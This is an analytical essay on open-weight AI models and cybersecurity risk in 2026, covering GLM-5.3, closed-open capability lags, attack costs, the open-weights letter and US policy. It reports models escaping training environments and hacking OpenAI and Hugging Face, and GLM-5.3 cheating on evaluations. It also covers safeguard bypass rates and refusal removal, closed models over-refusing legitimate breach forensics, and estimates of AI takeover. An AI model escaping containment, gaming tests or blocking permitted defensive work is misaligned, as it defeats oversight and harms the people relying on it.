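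In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping Mythos from the public no longer made much difference. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean the agencies thought nobody could keep such abilities from criminals any longer. Given CAISI's scores, this conclusion was premature for building exploits, though it looked more plausible two months later.

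Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights after a two-week delay for safety work. The announcement's title described the model's hacking abilities as "emergent", but Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. Abdullahi writes in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai showed further training could produce a stronger coding model without replacing the underlying model. If so, other developers could make similar gains fairly cheaply.

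In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find known flaws. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but trailed both on ExploitBench. A high CyberGym score does not mean a model will find new flaws at the same rate. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes, of which only 9 were previously unknown vulnerabilities when people checked them.

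*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that independent testing by the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks, but violated instructions in separate evaluations. If a model cheats to reach the right answer, its score may overstate its ability, though the rule-breaking itself would not matter to a criminal.

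### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In an analysis published on September 29, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits, but that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that the release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, and acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

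CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Without it, Anthropic's word would be weak evidence, because Anthropic sells a competing product. Z.ai also has a financial stake. It listed in Hong Kong in January at a value of $7 billion, and by July its market value was about $65 billion.

The comparison of safeguards matters less than the percentages suggest, because users can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. Even a bypass rate of zero would not have protected the downloaded version for long. In September, the programmer jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) described an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash whose makers said it refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. Even unaltered, GLM-5.2 did not refuse the work most useful to attackers. It turned down most openly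 malicious requests but accepted all ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it, because these looked like ordinary security research.

The report renewed the dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang over whether the United States should publish more open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from becoming concentrated. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it isn't evidence against Anthropic's findings about the model.

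### How far open models trail closed ones

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. Whether they can expect as much next time depends on the usual lag between closed and open models, and researchers have put it anywhere from three months to seven. Most start by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the new open one:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

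AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest were meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

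The other kind used simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one resembles a company network with about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and none has defenders who respond to an intrusion.

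CAISI combines several tests into one score using a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each task. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking on this scale, a lag of about four months. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

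Of two later estimates, one gave a longer lag and the other a shorter one. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
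| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Overall ability | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model may be close behind in programming but far behind in long attacks, as AISI's two results show. The choice of tasks can even change which model ranks higher. In dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security group reported that GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 on its private test, in which models must rediscover and exploit flaws the group had found itself. One of those flaws allowed an account takeover at a major American bank.

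The comparison also depends on which closed models are counted, and Raschka counted only those the public could use. Including a restricted model such as Mythos Preview makes open models look further behind the frontier. This is the better comparison for defenders, because they have the time between restricted use and open release to prepare.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured, because abilities improve in jumps. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from November and February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict when open models would repeat them. Within weeks of that warning, Z.ai repeated Mythos Preview's advance with an open model. Still, the ExploitBench scores show that open models could be only four months behind in June and yet far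 less capable than the closed models available at the time.

### What an attack costs

Open models are often cheaper to run, which may matter to an attacker as much as their being a few months out of date. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare what each model costs for one attempt on a simulated network with a budget of 100 million tokens. It also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

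| Model | One attempt on a network | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The short-task prices can be compared only between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro. V4-Pro's very low price is less useful than it looks for long attacks, because more attempts don't help much if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. On the company network, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model even when it was released.

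Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3-Flash had produced a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to an AI-written French news summary by Le Fil IA (2026). That figure is based on the price of Z.ai's own service, where the company can see the requests. Anyone who wants privacy has to pay to run the model on other machines.

Lambert thought this cost would keep many people from misusing the largest models. According to 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he replied to the alarm about Mythos that downloading weights does not give anyone a model's real-world abilities without the computing power and software to run it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. Defenders face the same obstacle, including the small organizations that are supposed to benefit most from open models.

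The argument that running costs limit misuse is strong for amateurs but weak for organized crime or governments. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe), the security writer Joshua Saxe estimated that eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere" would be enough to run GLM-5.2, and expected compressed versions to need less. After GLM-5.3-Flash came out, jyn estimated that the hardware to run it would cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000. Running costs can therefore delay wide misuse of a new ability, but perhaps only until somebody builds a smaller model that has it. They limit the scale of misuse for longer, because an attacker who wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs many chips.

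### Attackers who no longer need an account

Saxe worried more about secrecy than price. Before GLM-5.2, he argued, an attacker who wanted a strong AI agent had to use a company's service. The attacker could open accounts under false names and phrase requests innocently, but the company kept a record. If anyone later discovered the attack, that record could reveal its methods, targets and purpose. Saxe compared using a closed model to "hiding in a panopticon" and thought the risk of exposure had discouraged many attackers.

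Using a downloaded model leaves no such record with its developer. Saxe predicted an underground market in which criminals would rent access to private copies, much as they already sell stolen passwords and access to hacked company networks. Small gangs would not need their own chips or technical skill. Such a market would also weaken Lambert's point about cost, because sellers could spread the price of the machines over many customers.

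Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) gives some support for this. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint had seen users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. But a commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in the same way, since those were already quite powerful. The commenter suspected that large models were still hard to run privately and that criminals who rented them from another company still risked being watched.

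Nobody has measured how much being watched deterred misuse. Anthropic examined 832 cases from accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, so monitoring did not deter everyone. The bans also show that closed services can find such users and cut them off.

Saxe wanted the best closed models spread widely among security teams and their vendors, though he accepted that attackers would sometimes reach those models too. He thought the government and Anthropic were wrong to keep Mythos from defenders, because Anthropic monitors every use of it. His argument supports the view that open weights are dangerous, but it also counts against tight limits on closed models, and each side tends to quote only half of it.

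### The Hugging Face breach

The best example of an open model helping defenders came from an accident at OpenAI, a closed-model company. The accident was a loss of control rather than misuse. OpenAI was training models by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* recounts that the models broke out of their training environment, hacked OpenAI's internal systems and eventually got into Hugging Face. This took many weeks, and it was some time before everyone understood what had happened.

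In July, Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to investigate a break-in, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. Investigators have to study an attacker's code and methods, and a filter can easily misclassify that work as planning an attack. An organization that runs an open model doesn't need a company's permission to use it in an emergency, and it can keep sensitive evidence on its own machines.

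This is strong evidence that closed models' safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because a company can also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made its security model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

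Registration works well for a bank with a security department, but badly for a volunteer who maintains widely used software or a small company that first learns about the program on the day of a break-in. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported its view that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to customers chosen by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, a service that doesn't require publishing the weights.

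People also disagreed over what the breach showed about future attackers. In a post quoted by traeai, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" and a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed such incidents at the leading laboratories on faulty test environments that security standards from years ago would have prevented. That probably explains how the models got out, but not how they then got into another company's systems, which is what a criminal would want to copy.

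### Finding flaws and installing repairs

Shevlane and Dafoe had classed software as a field where publication often helps defenders, because a patch can remove a flaw completely and spread automatically. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does less to speed up the slow parts of defense, such as checking that a patch won't break a hospital's other equipment.

A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack everyone who has not yet updated. This is close to the situation that ExploitBench reproduces, since the model starts with a vulnerable version and the repair. For an organization in this position:

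days exposed = days until it installs the repair − days attackers need to build an exploit

Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a repair and attackers need 40 days to build an exploit, leaving the hospital exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 58 days. If AI also halves the hospital's time to 30 days, the hospital is still exposed for 28 days. It would have to install the repair within 22 days to be no worse off than before. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI can shift the balance toward attackers even when both sides have equal access to it. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (April 2026), Chmura likewise expected more attacks on flaws that were known but not yet repaired.

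The result is better where updates are automatic, as in web browsers, and where defenders find a flaw before attackers do, which a head start is meant to make possible. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview. Saxe observed in June that defenders had been fixing flaws found with frontier models far faster than attackers had exploited new ones. But the Z.ai and Glasswing totals are for flaws found, and attackers can still use a flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

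Some skeptics think models matter less to hacking than either side assumes. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. If so, restricting such models protects less than it seems to, and publishing them also helps defenders less. Both effects could still be large, because a tool that replaces scarce experts lets many more people find flaws.

Large organizations rarely depend on a single barrier. They use several, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in an opinion article, as CSET (2025) summarizes it, that AI could break down this layered defense because attackers can adapt and work on a large scale. Suppose there are four layers, and each independently stops 90 percent of attempts:

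chance that one attempt succeeds = 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000

A human team might never make 10,000 serious attempts to attack a network. With GLM-5.2, that many attempts would cost about $460,000 at AISI's prices, and on average one would succeed. A real defender would notice and block the attacker long before then, but neither this calculation nor AISI's simulated networks account for that. Attackers would be harder to notice if they spread their attempts over thousands of organizations.

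Even optimists about repair tend to think it has to happen quickly. jyn gave the software industry about a year to find and fix its flaws with frontier models. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) compared the contest between attackers and defenders to a treadmill that AI has sped up, and doubted that skill alone could keep defenders ahead of determined attackers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) expresses concern that focusing on who may use advanced models will draw money and attention away from improving weak systems. Governments could both restrict access and improve those systems, but a temporary restriction is worth little unless somebody uses the time to make repairs.

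### The attacks on record

Most of the well-documented AI-aided attacks used closed models. In Anthropic's 832 cases, attackers were using AI in the later and more complicated stages of their operations, and the attacks were becoming more autonomous. Many of the cases in the company's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* involved ordinary Claude models, not Mythos. The report argues that AI is dangerous less because it can build exploits than because it helps at every stage, which lets attackers move faster against more targets with fewer resources. If that is right, ExploitBench measures only part of the danger, and an open model could be useful to criminals well before it matches Mythos at building exploits.

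The evidence on open models is thinner. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But the attack may not have used an open model, because the software that directs an agent can be open while the model it calls is closed.

Misuse of a downloaded model is much harder to detect than misuse of a closed one, so the known cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous. The number of known cases depends on how visible each kind of misuse is as well as how common it is.

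About a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that advocates of restriction had in effect predicted unprecedented harm from models like it, and that little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden jump in danger.

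A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the industry would have to change how it handles software. He also cited an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so he treated the exploit as one step in a longer process.

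The October disclosures don't show that open models caused serious harm. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., November 30, 2026) listed recent troubles that included a loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, breaches at several software companies, and a halt to flights caused by a router upgrade, which was not an attack. Lambert pointed out that cryptocurrency companies suffered huge thefts long before AI could help.

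His original test is also flawed, because GLM-5.3 became public after defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. If their repairs prevented attacks, the quiet in September was partly due to the restriction, and it isn't evidence of what would have happened if everyone had obtained Mythos Preview in April.

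## The open-weights letter and the government response, July–December 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was nearly as capable as the best American models and cheaper to use. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, its success revived plans inside the Trump administration to keep Chinese models out of American businesses.

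### From Kimi K3 to the letter

In 2025, U.S. officials had considered several plans to restrict Chinese AI. The Commerce Department thought about adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American companies can't supply without a license, and it drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all of these plans. By July 2026, some of those officials had left, including Sriram Krishnan, and advocates of a harder line on China were gaining influence.

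One of Axios' sources described a slower alternative to a formal ban, with pressure applied through procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against companies that used Chinese models. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump who still advised the White House from outside, wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source accused these companies or their allies of bringing the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months.

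Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had begun offering a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, two weeks earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. Willison counted 235 signatories on August 2, and Microsoft's copy of the letter gave a total of more than 270 a day later.

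OpenAI and Google signed the letter, which calls on governments to expand access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions". It doesn't commit any signatory to publishing a model, so the two companies' signatures are weak evidence that they consider open frontier models safe. The signatures are still some evidence against the suspicion that every closed developer wants its open rivals banned.

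### What the letter claims about safety

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is mostly about access, competition and customers' control of their own data. It begins its safety argument by admitting that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This grants the fourth premise in the case for restriction. But the letter doesn't say what anyone might do with a modified model. Its only example of misuse is cyberattacks, and it never mentions biology.

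That omission matters because the claims that follow fit computer security much better than biology. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this, but a hospital with the attacker's model would still have no vaccine against a new virus.

The letter also says that openness lets many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. The claim is more convincing about finding them than about fixing them, because installing the fixes is often the slow part.

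Another claim is that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. This is true, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face are an example. Open models can fail in the same way. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it didn't enter anyone else's systems. But the developer of a closed model can do more after a failure. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and added controls. Moonshot could improve its next model, but it couldn't change the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

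The letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This is a good reason for a business that depends on one supplier to want alternatives. The implications for misuse are less clear, because having so few models makes each one a more valuable target for thieves but also leaves fewer places to guard.

The letter then compares AI with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security, and says that AI safety "may depend" on enabling more people to test models. This argument has the same limit as Mozilla's 2023 claim, because scrutiny helps with faults that developers can correct but much less with a dangerous ability that works as intended.

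The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, since regulators can learn from the early cases. But if the first demonstrated harm might be a pandemic, regulators would have to wait for the event the protections are meant to prevent.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and agreed with much of the letter.

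| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed |
| Economic benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, though he sees more competition only "for some use cases" |
| Distillation | Lawful technique; deal with abuses through targeted laws and contracts | Same remedy, with a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Developing safeguards | Open weights make this easier | Not necessarily |
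| Attack and defense | Broad access strengthens defenders | It may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Safety testing | Calls for rigorous evaluation, without saying whether the law should require it | Mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models |
| Chips for China | Not mentioned | Block sales and stop smuggling |

Anthropic wants two of Amodei's three proposals, chip controls and action against distillation, mainly to keep China's government from overtaking the United States. Chip controls would reduce misuse only indirectly, by slowing developers whom American law can't reach. Only the third proposal, mandatory testing, is aimed directly at cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue their own goals. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and he thinks testing would have to be global to work. He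 thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

The two sides could agree in July that there should be no ban on open weights and still disagree about whether Z.ai should have been allowed to publish GLM-5.3, which it released before the end of August. Amodei opposes a general ban, but in June he had proposed letting the government block any model that failed its tests. An open model with dangerous abilities would be more likely to fail because users can remove its safeguards. In July he called open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticized OpenAI's plans in 2015, found this statement ambiguous in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

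The companies' positions match their commercial interests. Chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and slow Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic on price. Neither fact shows whether the controls reduce misuse.

On July 28 more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Willison put the total at 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the petition, although his company had just signed the letter against restrictions. The positions are compatible, because the petition is about AI that automates AI development and the letter is about who may have the resulting models.

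### Distillation

A developer distills a model by sending it many requests, recording the answers, and training another model to imitate them. This takes much less computing than developing the same behavior from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against that company's rules.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused China in April of taking American developers' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then raised the matter with other governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of taking this property. Federal investigators concluded that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from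 American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it. If he is right, stopping it would give defenders longer to prepare for misuse before an equivalent open model appeared. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer. Distillation may not fully explain Chinese developers' progress, since the security group dualuse found that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a private hacking test. A law against distillation also wouldn't make any published model less dangerous.

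Developers can act without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic stopped customers from editing conversation histories, a practice that had helped some of them extract the model's reasoning, and separated its newer models from older ones more strictly. Critics say Anthropic is poorly placed to object to distillation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect how far distillation narrows the gap.

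### The investors and the "DMV for AI"

Andreessen Horowitz was one of the letter's first signatories, and its podcast covered the subject that weekend. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the firm's co-founder argued that open models are critical to security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a handful of companies dominated AI. A day later, in *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the former Microsoft executive said that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they didn't yet understand, and that existing laws might cover many of the risks.

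Trump's June 2 executive order also relied on existing law, directing prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI. The objection to Andreessen's similar argument in 2023 applies here too, since the threat of prosecution does little to stop someone willing to die in an attack.

In August, Sacks objected specifically to the idea of a testing agency, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. He expected models to wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, pulled ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* also reports an underlying disagreement between the two men. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", while he believes Amodei considers it "too powerful to distribute".

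Sacks made these remarks in the exchange that followed a long post by Amodei responding to criticism from another investor, Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or models below a certain cost or ability. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he thought open models solve only part of that problem because people still need expensive computers to train and run them.

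Kahn replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, and most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. The restaurant comparison helps rebut the claim that any regulation destroys competition, but it doesn't fit the proposal well. Health inspectors visit kitchens occasionally and don't have to approve each new dish. Testing every frontier model before release is closer to how governments approve medicines, which takes a long time.

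The length of the queue would depend on how many models the rule covers and how long each test takes. The voluntary reviews in Trump's June order last up to 30 days. Estimates of the lag between closed and open models in 2026 ranged from three to seven months, so a full 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a third of an American developer's lead. Officials could reduce this loss by testing a model while the company was still preparing to sell it.

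Kahn pointed out that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. Those rules don't require dangerous models to pass a test, so they are only a partial rebuttal to Sacks. In November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If the standards apply to releases of open weights, Sacks's prediction will be wrong on an important point.

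### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Alexander expected open weights to prove unsustainable, but in August he argued against campaigning for restrictions. He had changed his mind about part of his 2015 argument, in which he had assumed that anyone with the published algorithms could become a frontier developer. Improving a model turned out to take enormous computing power, so most people who download one can use it but can't build a better one.

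He argues for waiting because governments hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once a small one happens. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should use their limited influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects hacking to give enough warning, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars' worth of damage, governments will act long before the internet collapses.

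Alexander found bioterrorism scarier but applied the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack by someone outside a government kills nobody. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and he expected that to be enough to prompt a ban.

He gave the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attack at all between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The historical record gives a rough idea of how likely that is. The database that RAND cited in 2024 lists 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or 0.72 a year. If attacks are independent of one another and continue at that rate, then:

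chance of no attack in one year = e^(−0.72) ≈ 49 percent

If the dangerous interval lasts only six months, the chance of no attack is about 70 percent. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI tripled the number of attacks, the chance of a year without an attack would fall to about 12 percent. He also thought that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

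Those figures favor his argument because they count any biological attack as a warning. Most attackers might not use AI, and investigators might never find out if one had used a downloaded model. A ban after the warning would also leave every previously published model in circulation. Waiting therefore works only if the models available when the warning comes cannot yet enable the larger disaster.

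The plan also assumes that advocates of restriction would lose if they fought now. That was plausible in August, when more than 270 organizations had signed the letter. Alexander wanted people who shared his worries to state their predictions openly and then wait to see whether they came true.

### Accepting misuse to reduce a larger danger

Some people who fear loss of control more than terrorism think the benefits of releasing dangerous open models probably exceed the harms. Greenblatt (2025) reached this conclusion in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a LessWrong post published after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, despite estimating that open models able to help amateurs substantially with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average.

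Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's count. The post puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

The estimate would reach 100,000 only if the added chance were about 0.33 percent or some of the pandemics were much deadlier than Covid. Greenblatt stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. One reader thought 0.1 percent was too low. Another doubted that terrorists try to maximize deaths, since many simpler ways of causing great damage go unused.

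At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the economic benefits of open release were that large. The chance that AI will eventually take over, which Greenblatt put at roughly 30 percent, changed the answer. Open weights might make a takeover less likely by letting researchers outside the companies study and alter capable models, and by showing the public what AI can do.

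The reduction in risk would not have to be large. With 8 billion people alive:

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00125 percent

Counting only deaths, a year of open release would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a little more than a thousandth of a percentage point. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or be confident whether release raises or lowers the risk. Greenblatt listed effects that would raise it, such as helping more developers advance AI. A commenter added that near-frontier models would reach governments such as North Korea's. If these effects raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, they would double the expected number of deaths.

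The research benefit was also in doubt. According to one reply, safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with versions a small fraction of the size. If so, developers could preserve most of the benefit by publishing only small models. Greenblatt accepted that this was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

Greenblatt did not recommend publishing dangerous models. Greenblatt called doing so "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and said a company that made the decision alone would be acting aggressively. The post advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign for such releases or use their influence to fight them, but to press companies to keep their safety promises, filter virology out of training data and support better DNA screening. Greenblatt also said open weights would probably become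 harmful under certain conditions, including when models can speed up AI research by about half or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The post's June 2025 conclusion is therefore a poor guide to the strongest open models of late 2026 unless someone checks those conditions again.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects the argument that cheap open models discourage investment in better ones, making open weights "inherently decelerationist." People who want faster progress see that effect as a drawback, but Greenblatt mentioned it as a speculative benefit, since lower profits for the leading companies might slow the race.

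### What Washington's measures can reach

By the end of November, American and Chinese authorities had several measures in force or under discussion, and private groups had gone to court. The measures apply to different parties, and many mainly concern economic competition or dependence on China.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | In force | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Preventing cyberattacks |
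| August testing framework | Presented to companies, not published | Developers of closed models that volunteer | National security, including misuse |
| Chip export controls | In force | Sellers of advanced chips | Competition with China |
| Entity List | Includes Z.ai | American companies that deal with those listed | Competition and national security |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | American companies that use them | Reducing dependence on China |
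| House committees' proposals | Not law | Mainly federal contractors and critical infrastructure | Dependence and hidden flaws |
| China's draft export controls | Draft, with advance registration required | Chinese exporters | Control of technology, and preventing misuse |
| Lawsuit against five developers | Filed | The companies sued | Stopping frontier development |

The June 2 order was a weaker version of the one Trump had planned to sign on May 21. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered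 frontier models". Their developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out any mandatory license and does not call for tests of biological abilities.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, and it tries to get better defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures could help against attackers using any model, including a downloaded Chinese one. They are the part of the order most likely to reduce misuse of open weights, because they don't depend on the developer's cooperation.

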